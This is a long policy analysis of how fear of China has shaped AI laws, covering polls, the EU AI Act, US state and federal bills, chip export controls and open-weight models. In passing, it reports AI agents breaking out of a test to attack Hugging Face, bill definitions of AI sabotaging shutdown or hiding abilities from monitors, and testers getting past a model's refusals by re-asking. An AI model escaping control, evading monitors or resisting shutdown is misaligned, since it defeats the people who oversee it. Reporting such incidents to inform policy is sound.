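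Foreigners cannot vote members of Congress out of office, and how much this matters depends on the kind of harm. A law that makes American AI safer for Americans usually makes it safer for foreigners too, because a system that cannot escape in the United States cannot reach other countries. American voters therefore have a selfish reason to support such a law. Foreigners' lack of a vote does more damage when a government uses AI against them on purpose. Anthropic's exception for surveillance covered only Americans, and its statement supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence. Slotkin's bill would specifically forbid spying on Americans. Foreigners are also the people most likely to die from an unreliable autonomous weapon.

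Treaties can give other countries some voice, and international law already protects civilians in war, but both are weaker protections than a vote. Still, foreigners have no more control over Anthropic's board or the Pentagon than over Congress, and a legislature can at least invite them to testify in public. Supporters of the "enemy will do it anyway" argument can add that Americans have no vote in Beijing either, and that Chinese citizens cannot remove their government. This is a good reason to fear a Chinese lead, but it doesn't show that American decisions about AI should be less democratic.

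### What voters say

If a legislature's claim to decide rests on the people it represents, their opinions about AI matter. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll by the news agency and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. It found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". The article doesn't give the sample size or the full question, and people who answered "too fast" may not support a law or accept any sacrifice.

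In 2025, Gallup ran a survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants the United States to stay ahead of its rivals in technology. Respondents chose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. The Pew Research Center asked more broadly, with no mention of a trade-off, whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough.

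| Poll | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | American adults | 64% say AI is developing "too fast" |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 American adults | 80% prefer safety rules even if AI develops more slowly; 9% prefer speed |
| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 American adults | 58% worry that regulation will not go far enough; 21% that it will go too far |

Gallup offered a choice between safety rules and speed without mentioning a rival, so the 80% who chose rules did not necessarily reject the rival argument. In the same survey, about four in five respondents said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least three in five must therefore have wanted both safety rules and an American lead.

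The Gallup question also left out how much more slowly AI would develop. On the figures given earlier, the cost of ordinary testing rules shortens the American lead by about three days, while a complete halt to American development would erase it in roughly a year. A respondent who supported testing rules but opposed a halt would give Gallup the same answer as someone who supported both.

Naming China in a poll question would not necessarily improve the measurement, because the answers depend heavily on the wording. A question about safety rules "even if China overtakes the United States" makes people assume that the rules would lose the United States its lead, which is one of the premises in dispute. The answers would measure how much people fear defeat, and a small majority for speed would not show that they believed Johnson's prediction. A question about rules "even if China does not adopt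 them" leaves the result of the race open, and one about rules "that China also adopts" removes the objection that China will go ahead anyway. A careful pollster would put all three questions to similar samples and state how long the delay would be. The difference between the answers to the first two would show how much of the public's caution comes from expecting to lose.

The November midterm elections are a different kind of evidence because the votes had consequences. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, and they interpret the Democratic victory as a mandate to act on AI. But the poll combined the two subjects, so a voter angry about a data center's electricity use and a voter afraid of losing control of AI would have given the same answer, though they might want quite different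 laws.

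## What limits have legislatures passed, and has fear of rivals weakened them?

The Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 will inherit very little federal law on AI. Congress has passed one notable statute against a harm that AI makes easier, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. The House approved it by 409 votes to 2 and the Senate without objection. The argument about China gave nobody a reason to vote against it. But Congress has passed nothing that limits which frontier models companies may build or release. Europe and individual American states have passed the laws that come closest.

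### Which laws can stop a system?

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It classes others as high-risk, including AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Before selling a high-risk system, a company will have to document it, test it and show that it meets the law's requirements.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must test such a model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If these measures are not enough, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

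California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups all three laws together as transparency legislation.

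| Law | Whom it covers | Largest fine | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that make or use AI in sensitive fields | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes, from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | The same | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500 million | $1 million per violation | No |
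| New York's RAISE Act | The largest frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |

Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, proposed that the state license private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. This would encourage companies to accept inspection but could not keep an uncertified model off the market.

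None of these laws can stop a company from building a model. The EU Act exempts research and development before a system reaches the market. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but the state cannot order them to stop. If a system escaped its developer's control before release, no regulator would have had the power to halt the work.

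### How long did the laws take?

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT launched. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, but its duties apply in stages. The table counts the time from each law's first proposal to the date companies must comply.

| Duty | Proposed | Applies from | Time taken |
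|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans on certain uses | April 2021 | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
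| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |

Amodei writes that AI models took only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. The EU's high-risk duties will have taken well over six years to arrive. Delay has some advantages, though, since the Commission's draft contained no rules for general-purpose models and legislators had time to add them after ChatGPT showed why they might be needed. The state laws arrived faster partly because they require much less.

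Amodei thinks lawmakers move slowly, but he wants them to pass stricter laws. He says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could say exactly how AI would become dangerous or how to test for it, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He saw this happen with Anthropic's own safety policy, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up almost all of the effort. Disclosure was a way to gather evidence for better rules. He thinks that evidence arrived in 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved able to threaten critical infrastructure through cyberattacks.

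His model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests and certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release or reverse it. The evaluators could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, similar to the idea behind SB 813.

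Amodei's old objection to early rules still applies, because a statute passed in 2027 would still govern the systems of 2030. The proposal reduces the problem by writing the four dangers and the power to block into law and leaving the tests to evaluators who can revise them. Amodei makes this case in the same essay that calls for democracies to stay ahead of China. He is as worried about rivals as most opponents of regulation, and he has concluded that the United States can adopt binding tests despite the competition.

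### How the power to block a release disappeared

California nearly had such a power two years earlier. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. It would also have required them to be able to shut the model down completely and to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener, that left out the release ban, the shutdown requirement and the audits.

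New York weakened its bill in a similar way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that removed the prohibition and cut the fines by 90%.

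Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks changes like these are part of a pattern. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety rules because they expect faster AI development to make them more secure. He says this makes sense only if a country's lead in AI lasts, rules slow developers greatly, and moving faster without safeguards makes the country safer. He thinks all three claims are false, and that they survive because they suit companies that want to avoid oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

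His evidence is stronger on how much rules shorten a lead than on how long a lead lasts. The earlier estimate that ordinary testing rules would shorten the American lead by about three days supports him on the first point. To show that leads disappear quickly, he cites a gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, but the gap on other measures was widening again by late 2026. Even if the argument about rivals is bad, legislators may have weakened a law for some other reason.

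The industry used this argument to oppose SB 1047. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". It traces the tactic back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators that limits on facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In its 2025 submission to the Trump administration, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, using it to support requests ranging from faster data centre construction to looser copyright rules. Transformer is not neutral in this dispute, since its main funder is a foundation with close links to Anthropic, but these statements are public.

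In vetoing SB 1047, Newsom also objected that it would regulate models by their size and cost, regardless of their use, and could give the public a false sense of security. California also had a large technology industry to protect from rules that other states did not have. After the veto, he asked a group of academics for advice, and their report favoured disclosure, which SB 53 then required. Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047 because he doubted that anyone could yet write the right rules. So a governor who was not thinking about China could also have vetoed the bill.

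New York's amended act closely followed California's, which spared companies from meeting two different standards. Lobbying probably mattered too. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had launched a political fund called Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million and promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". A month before Hochul signed, the fund chose Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, as its first target in a congressional race. Donors can use the rival argument as a patriotic reason to oppose a bill that would also cost them money, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the argument or the money persuaded a politician.

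### Why did Europe delay?

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. The Commission had proposed the change in November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Mozilla estimates that the length of task the best closed models can complete doubles about every 5.5 months. If that continues, that length will grow about sevenfold during the 16-month delay.

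EU politicians did talk about competition. Marilena Raouna, a minister from Cyprus, which held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council, called the Omnibus a step towards "a more competitive European Union", according to Politis' *Council Gives Final Approval to Simplified EU Artificial Intelligence Rules*. But businesses were also worried about the August deadline because officials had not finished the technical standards they needed to follow, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission was also loosening rules unrelated to AI. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists ten such packages, on subjects including farming, chemicals and the car industry.

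The details of the Omnibus suggest that a race to build the most powerful AI was not the main concern. If it had been, legislators would have wanted to relax the duties for the largest general-purpose models, which fall on the companies in that race. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amended text, finds that they rolled back no rules already in force, including these duties. They gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They also banned AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, starting in December 2026. The duties they delayed fall largely on ordinary businesses that sell or use AI. Europe feared being poorer than its competitors, which is a milder version of the rival argument and has little to do with safety from a hostile power.

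In November 2023, while the EU's AI Act was still under negotiation, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing its binding duties on general-purpose models with codes of conduct. France and Germany hoped that their own promising developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, could compete with American companies. The European Parliament resisted, and the final law kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest ones for the largest models. This is the clearest case in which fear of foreign competitors narrowed a limit on frontier AI, and those competitors came from an allied country.

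### Has Washington overridden the states?

In American politics, the argument about rivals has had its greatest influence on preemption, the use of federal law to override state law. On May 22, 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters of this provision said the United States would lose the race with China without it.

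Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued for a pause on state AI laws when he testified to a House subcommittee that month. He said that states were considering about a thousand AI bills and that a company working across the country could not follow dozens of conflicting rules. He warned that such rules would hurt small firms most and waste the United States' advantage over China. He called for a "learning period" and pointed out that Congress had restrained state taxes on internet access in 1998, when the internet was young.

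Thierer's point about conflicting rules is good even without the argument about China. A California law affects models used by Texans, who cannot vote in California. But the House bill offered no national safeguards to replace the ones it would have suspended. States gave up some revenue in the 1998 case, whereas the ten-year ban would have removed their residents' protection from deepfakes and discrimination, harms that China's choices do not affect.

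On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws. This was a heavy defeat for the argument about rivals, though the margin overstates it. Negotiations over a five-year version had collapsed the day before, and many senators who would have accepted that version had no reason to vote for a ban that was going to fail. Still, fear of China did not outweigh local interests. Republican governors and state attorneys general objected to losing their powers, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's musicians from AI imitations.

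President Trump then tried to get the same result without Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, asked for comments on a policy statement in which it claims that some state laws already conflict with federal rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, objects that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

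One state, Colorado, weakened its AI law under this pressure. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination by systems that make important decisions about people. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to disclose when they use such systems. The lawsuits probably contributed to the change, but Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the state had already postponed it once. The threat from Washington did not stop New York and Illinois from legislating.

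The presidential orders have had a clearer effect on the federal government's own powers. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, which had required developers to share safety test results for the most powerful models with the government. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 proved Trump right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same. But the Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier, so R1 can't have prompted it. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 ruled out mandatory licensing of new models before release.

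The White House accord of September 2026, which Trump signed with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, did not change this. AP reports that it relies mostly on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, and leaves room for later regulation. Companies may go further without any law. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that, shortly before Sanders's speech of December 2, Amodei announced a halt to the development of Anthropic's most advanced models because humans might lose control of them. If the report is accurate, Anthropic has done more than any statute requires, but no statute would prevent it from resuming development.

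Fear of rivals has also strengthened one kind of limit. Lau and colleagues report that in late 2026 Speaker Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding restrictions on chip exports to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Nvidia opposes such limits, arguing that America wins by getting the world to use its technology. But members of Congress who won't restrict American developers because they fear China are willing, for the same reason, to restrict what an American company sells there.

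### The federal bills that could stop a system

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the narrowest of the bills that would let the federal government shut a model down. It would apply to systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. These companies would have to report dangerous incidents within 15 days and keep the means to shut a system down.

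If an incident occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company could appeal, but would have to obey during the appeal. Fines would run up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. At the maximum fine for defiance, a company with $500 million in annual revenue from covered systems, the minimum to qualify, would lose a year of that revenue in 25 days. A company with $50 billion could defy an order for a year and lose about 15% of that year's revenue.

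The definition of an incident includes an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down or hiding its abilities from monitors, even if nobody is hurt, so the government would not have to wait for a disaster. But it excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test when they broke out, and a company could argue that such an escape was part of the test.

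The bill could also be abused. It counts a system as out of control if it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, including by disobeying instructions in a "high-stakes context". A government determined to punish Anthropic might try to apply this to a model that refused a military order. The bill does let companies go to court to challenge orders issued under it, and it requires a report to Congress. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would have 90 days to write the rules, and it has lost staff and money, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

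The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power would cover the stage that the European and state laws leave out. In September 2025, Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced a stricter bill, which would forbid the release of any advanced system whose developer had not submitted it for federal evaluation, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on it since the Senate sent it to committee that month.

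Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go furthest. It would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, which is the level at which the EU begins to require safety tests and a tenth of California's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, used about twice that much, so the bill would cover almost every frontier model of the past three years. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or release any they were holding back, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that people who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, while others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

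The pause has no fixed end date, so its length would depend on how quickly a president appointed the department's staff. A president who disliked the law could end the pause early by filling the department with lenient regulators, and one who wanted to stop AI could prolong it by leaving the department half empty. The ban's definition includes systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", according to Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. That is too vague for a law with criminal penalties, because some people would say that current models already meet it.

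### After the midterms

In January Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican help, but in the Senate they will need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate. To override a veto they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump objects to anything that might hold the industry back, so the Sanders and Casar bill has almost no chance of becoming law before 2029 unless he changes his mind. Sanders still plans to reintroduce it.

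The FRONTIER Act has better prospects, but its sponsors disagree about how far it should override state laws. The June 2026 version would have blocked some state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She would also require companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build new AI. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

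The technology industry wants a single national standard, but Trahan's version would still let states add stricter rules. If she loses Obernolte's support over this, it will be harder to find four Republican senators to back the bill. If she restores the three-year block on state rules to win them over, the law could freeze those rules at the level California and New York chose before Mythos and leave only the federal government able to respond to the next surprise. The trade might still be worthwhile, because the federal bill would create a power to halt development that no state has.

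States will probably not wait for the result. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, two days before the new Congress meets.

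## How far can one country's law limit AI built abroad?

California can fine a company in San Francisco, but politicians who argue that "the enemy will do it anyway" are worried about companies in Beijing and Hangzhou. A legislature can put pressure on a foreign developer either by setting conditions for selling to its citizens, as the European Union does, or by stopping the developer from buying something it needs, as the United States does with advanced chips.

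### Conditions for selling in Europe

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a model or system on the European market, wherever the company is based or trained the model. It also covers foreign companies when people in the EU use their systems' output. Once the rules on high-risk AI take effect, a firm in Singapore that ranks job applicants for a client in Madrid will have to follow them. The maximum fine for a banned use is €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, according to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo* (2026).

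A European fine matters only to a company with European sales or assets to lose. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled Italians' personal data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing the data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. However, people in Italy could still download the model's parameters and run the model themselves.

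The Act also exempts AI built only for military or national security purposes, and it does not cover a model that a foreign company keeps inside its laboratory. So European market rules offer no protection against a Chinese weapon, or against a system that escapes from a laboratory in Shenzhen before anyone sells it.

Supporters of the Act hope it will also change how companies behave outside Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect. She argues that the EU does not have to force its standards on anyone, because "market forces alone are often sufficient" (quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act*). For example, a chemical company that has to leave a substance out of its European products may find it cheaper to leave it out everywhere.

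*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* lists the five conditions of Bradford's theory. The market must be too large to abandon, the regulator must be capable, and its rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. Companies must be unable to escape the rules by moving, which is usually true of consumer rules because the customers stay where they are. Finally, making one product for the whole world must be cheaper than making a separate one for Europe. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* explains that other governments may also copy the law itself, partly because of the EU's reputation as a regulator.

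The fifth condition holds for some AI rules but not others. A company can easily add a warning label or a content filter for European users only. But training a separate frontier model for Europe would be very expensive, and a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack has the same result in Texas as in France. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for the Act's duties to test the largest models. Those duties also matter most for harms that cross borders.

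### What companies have done so far

The most widely reported evidence for a Brussels effect comes from a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies, which Hajdari describes. Only 13% of the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those mentioned the AI Act when explaining how they govern AI. Of the companies that mentioned the Act, 47% had their headquarters outside the EU, which is about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample. Many of them probably sell in Europe and have to obey the Act anyway, so mentioning it does not show that they apply its rules to customers elsewhere.

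Four leading American developers, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI, have accepted at least parts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that explains how to meet the AI Act's duties. The foundation's report attributes this to their wish to keep access to the European market. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025.

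Some companies withhold their products instead. Fortune (2025) complained that OpenAI's video generator Sora was unavailable in the EU and Britain, and listed earlier delays by Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and found that 11% reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7% for Britain. For Meta, the EU figure was about 26%. Meta's licences for some models that handle images excluded people and companies based in the EU.

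GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 delays and refusals in the two markets mainly to regulation, above all to data protection law. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, but the Commission could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, after the study ended. The delays became rarer, and the researchers found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. All four companies are American, so the study offers little evidence about how Chinese companies respond.

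Other companies have resisted the rules or ignored them. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American firms fought earlier European laws in court or changed only the products they sold in Europe. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the material they used to train a general-purpose model. When enforcement began, researchers assessed 39 summaries and found 20 more missing, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The researchers also criticised Google for publishing one document for a family of models that it had trained in different ways.

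Few governments have copied the Act. CEPA, a Washington think tank, named Peru as the clearest imitator and found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. The European rules have changed the conduct of some large American companies that want European customers, which is useful because those companies build the most capable models. The rules have had much less influence on Chinese developers, whom the rival argument is about.

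### Cutting off the chips

American law can reach Chinese developers because Nvidia, an American company, designs the best AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of them, but under the "foreign direct product rule" the United States claims the right to restrict goods made abroad with American technology. Since October 2022 it has used this rule and others to keep the most advanced chips, and much of the equipment for making them, out of China.

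Controlling the supply of chips gives the United States more influence over AI built abroad than controlling access to its market, because China has no good substitute for the chips. In *AI and the American Dream*, his June 2026 Senate testimony, David Feith (2026), a former Trump administration official who supports tighter controls, estimated American production that year at about 6.9 million units of one advanced Nvidia chip. He put production by Huawei, China's leading chip designer, at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. He added that China still cannot make advanced chips at scale, partly because the Netherlands has refused since 2019 to sell it the most precise chip-printing machines.

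Congress passed the export control law in 2018 but left the decisions to the executive, which has changed its mind repeatedly. The Trump administration blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. On December 2, Anthropic's head of national security warned senators against selling China chips as good as the H200. Chhabra (2025) argues in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that relaxing the controls would be "strategic folly". Trump approved the H200 sales days later in return for a quarter of the revenue.

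Administrative gaps have mattered as much as deliberate decisions. In May 2025 the administration stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule on chip exports without formally replacing it. That apparently let the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips in places such as Malaysia for about a year, until the Commerce Department declared on May 31, 2026 that such sales needed a licence. Chinese companies could also rent chips over the internet, including some in Virginia data centres, as Feith pointed out. Tom's Hardware reports that data centres in Asia have had more computing power than they can rent out since the November 2026 rule against such rentals abroad.

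Smuggling is harder to stop. Feith cites an independent estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to send servers worth $2.5 billion to China through Malaysia.

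Smuggling reduces the American lead by less than one might expect from these numbers. At the rate used earlier, 3.25 months of progress for each doubling of computing power, China would be about two months further behind without its smuggled chips. The lowest estimate gives about one month and the highest just under four. Chip controls can still do most of what their supporters want even when some chips are smuggled.

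The Cairo Review estimates the controls' damage to chip companies at hundreds of billions of dollars, notes that China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths, and argues that the controls make an international agreement on AI safety impossible. Critics also object that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Feith answers that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail, which the United States never restricted in the same way. This shows that Beijing wants self-reliance with or without the controls, but they could still speed up its efforts.

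Chip controls also cannot require anyone to be careful. They slow a Chinese hospital's diagnostic model along with a dangerous one, and a company that is short of chips has a reason to use fewer of them for safety tests. They reduce harm from a rival's AI by weakening the rival, and they reduce the risk of a Chinese system escaping human control only by delaying when China can build such a system.

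### How much would move abroad?

A limit at home may also increase the restricted activity abroad. Economists who study climate policy call this leakage, and they have measured it better than anyone has for AI. If a carbon tax cuts emissions by 100 tonnes at home and raises them by 20 tonnes elsewhere, the leakage rate is 20% and global emissions fall by 80 tonnes. If the rate were above 100%, the tax would increase global emissions.

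Early forecasts of carbon leakage varied widely. In 2005 the economist Mustafa Babiker published a model in which leakage could reach 130%. In 2014 Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion combined 25 forecasting studies and found an average of 14%, with most estimates between 5% and 25%.

Studies of Europe's carbon price, introduced in 2005, have mostly found little evidence that it pushed emissions abroad. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan (2019) found no shift in European manufacturing trade. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) found no evidence that multinational companies moved emissions out of Europe. Jonathan Colmer and colleagues (2024) found that regulated French manufacturers cut emissions by 14% to 16% without shrinking or moving work abroad. But Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2015) estimated that countries with targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate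 treaty, increased the carbon content of their imports from countries without targets by about 8%.

These results do not prove that leakage is always small. Carbon permits were cheap in the years studied, and governments gave manufacturers most of theirs for free. Studies of factories also leave out an effect that the forecasts include, which is that when Europe burns less coal and oil, world prices fall and other countries burn more. Similarly, if Congress capped the computing power that American companies could use to train AI, Nvidia would have more chips to sell elsewhere. The cap would therefore leak more without export controls.

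AI development might move abroad to avoid regulation more easily than steel or cement production, because software costs almost nothing to move. A company needs years to build a steel mill abroad, but it can rent a foreign data centre within days, and its customers can use the model from anywhere. Chinese companies have rented foreign data centres to get around American controls.

A frontier developer needs rich customers and huge numbers of scarce chips, which few countries could supply. If a law covered everyone who sells to Americans, as the EU's AI Act covers everyone who sells to Europeans, a company would gain little by moving its head office. Sam Altman suggested in May 2023 that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, and within days he said it had no plans to leave. Modest testing rules would therefore probably push little AI development abroad,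 but a pause of several years would give investors and researchers a much stronger reason to go elsewhere.

If the activity that moves becomes more dangerous, leakage costs more. Let *L* be the share that moves and *k* the danger of the activity abroad relative to its danger at home. The limit then achieves

1 − *kL*

of the reduction in risk that it would achieve without leakage. At the average forecast for carbon, 14%, a limit on an activity that became twice as dangerous abroad would still achieve 72% of its purpose, and the activity would have to become more than seven times as dangerous before the limit did harm. At 50% leakage, twice as dangerous would be enough to cancel the benefit.

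Leakage is the additional foreign activity that a law causes. It excludes models that Chinese laboratories would have trained anyway, although people who make the rival argument often count these models against the American law. Leakage can be negative, because foreign laboratories that copy American models have less to copy when American companies release fewer.

### Models that nobody can recall

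On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic turned both models off for everybody that night (Fortune, 2026). The government never published the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*) and withdrew it on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). One government was able to make two closed models unavailable worldwide within hours, but it could not have done this to an open-weight model, because thousands of people would already have had copies.

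Open-weight models also lose most of their protections when their developers publish them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a company can monitor users, block dangerous requests and ban offenders only while it controls access. The company can train a model to refuse, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. According to The Decoder, later tests by the British and American governments found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting.

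Open-weight models also have benefits that make legislators reluctant to ban them. Users can run them without sending private data to a company, and researchers can study their inner workings. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into the platform. Washington considered a ban on open models in 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The White House's voluntary review of new models reportedly does not cover open ones.

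A legislature could forbid its own companies to publish dangerous models and stop domestic platforms from hosting foreign ones. The main platforms, GitHub and Hugging Face, are American, as the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) points out, so a US ban on hosting would inconvenience users. But determined users could share the files directly or download them from a site in another country. CEPS concludes that restraint by the makers of closed models works only until open models catch up.

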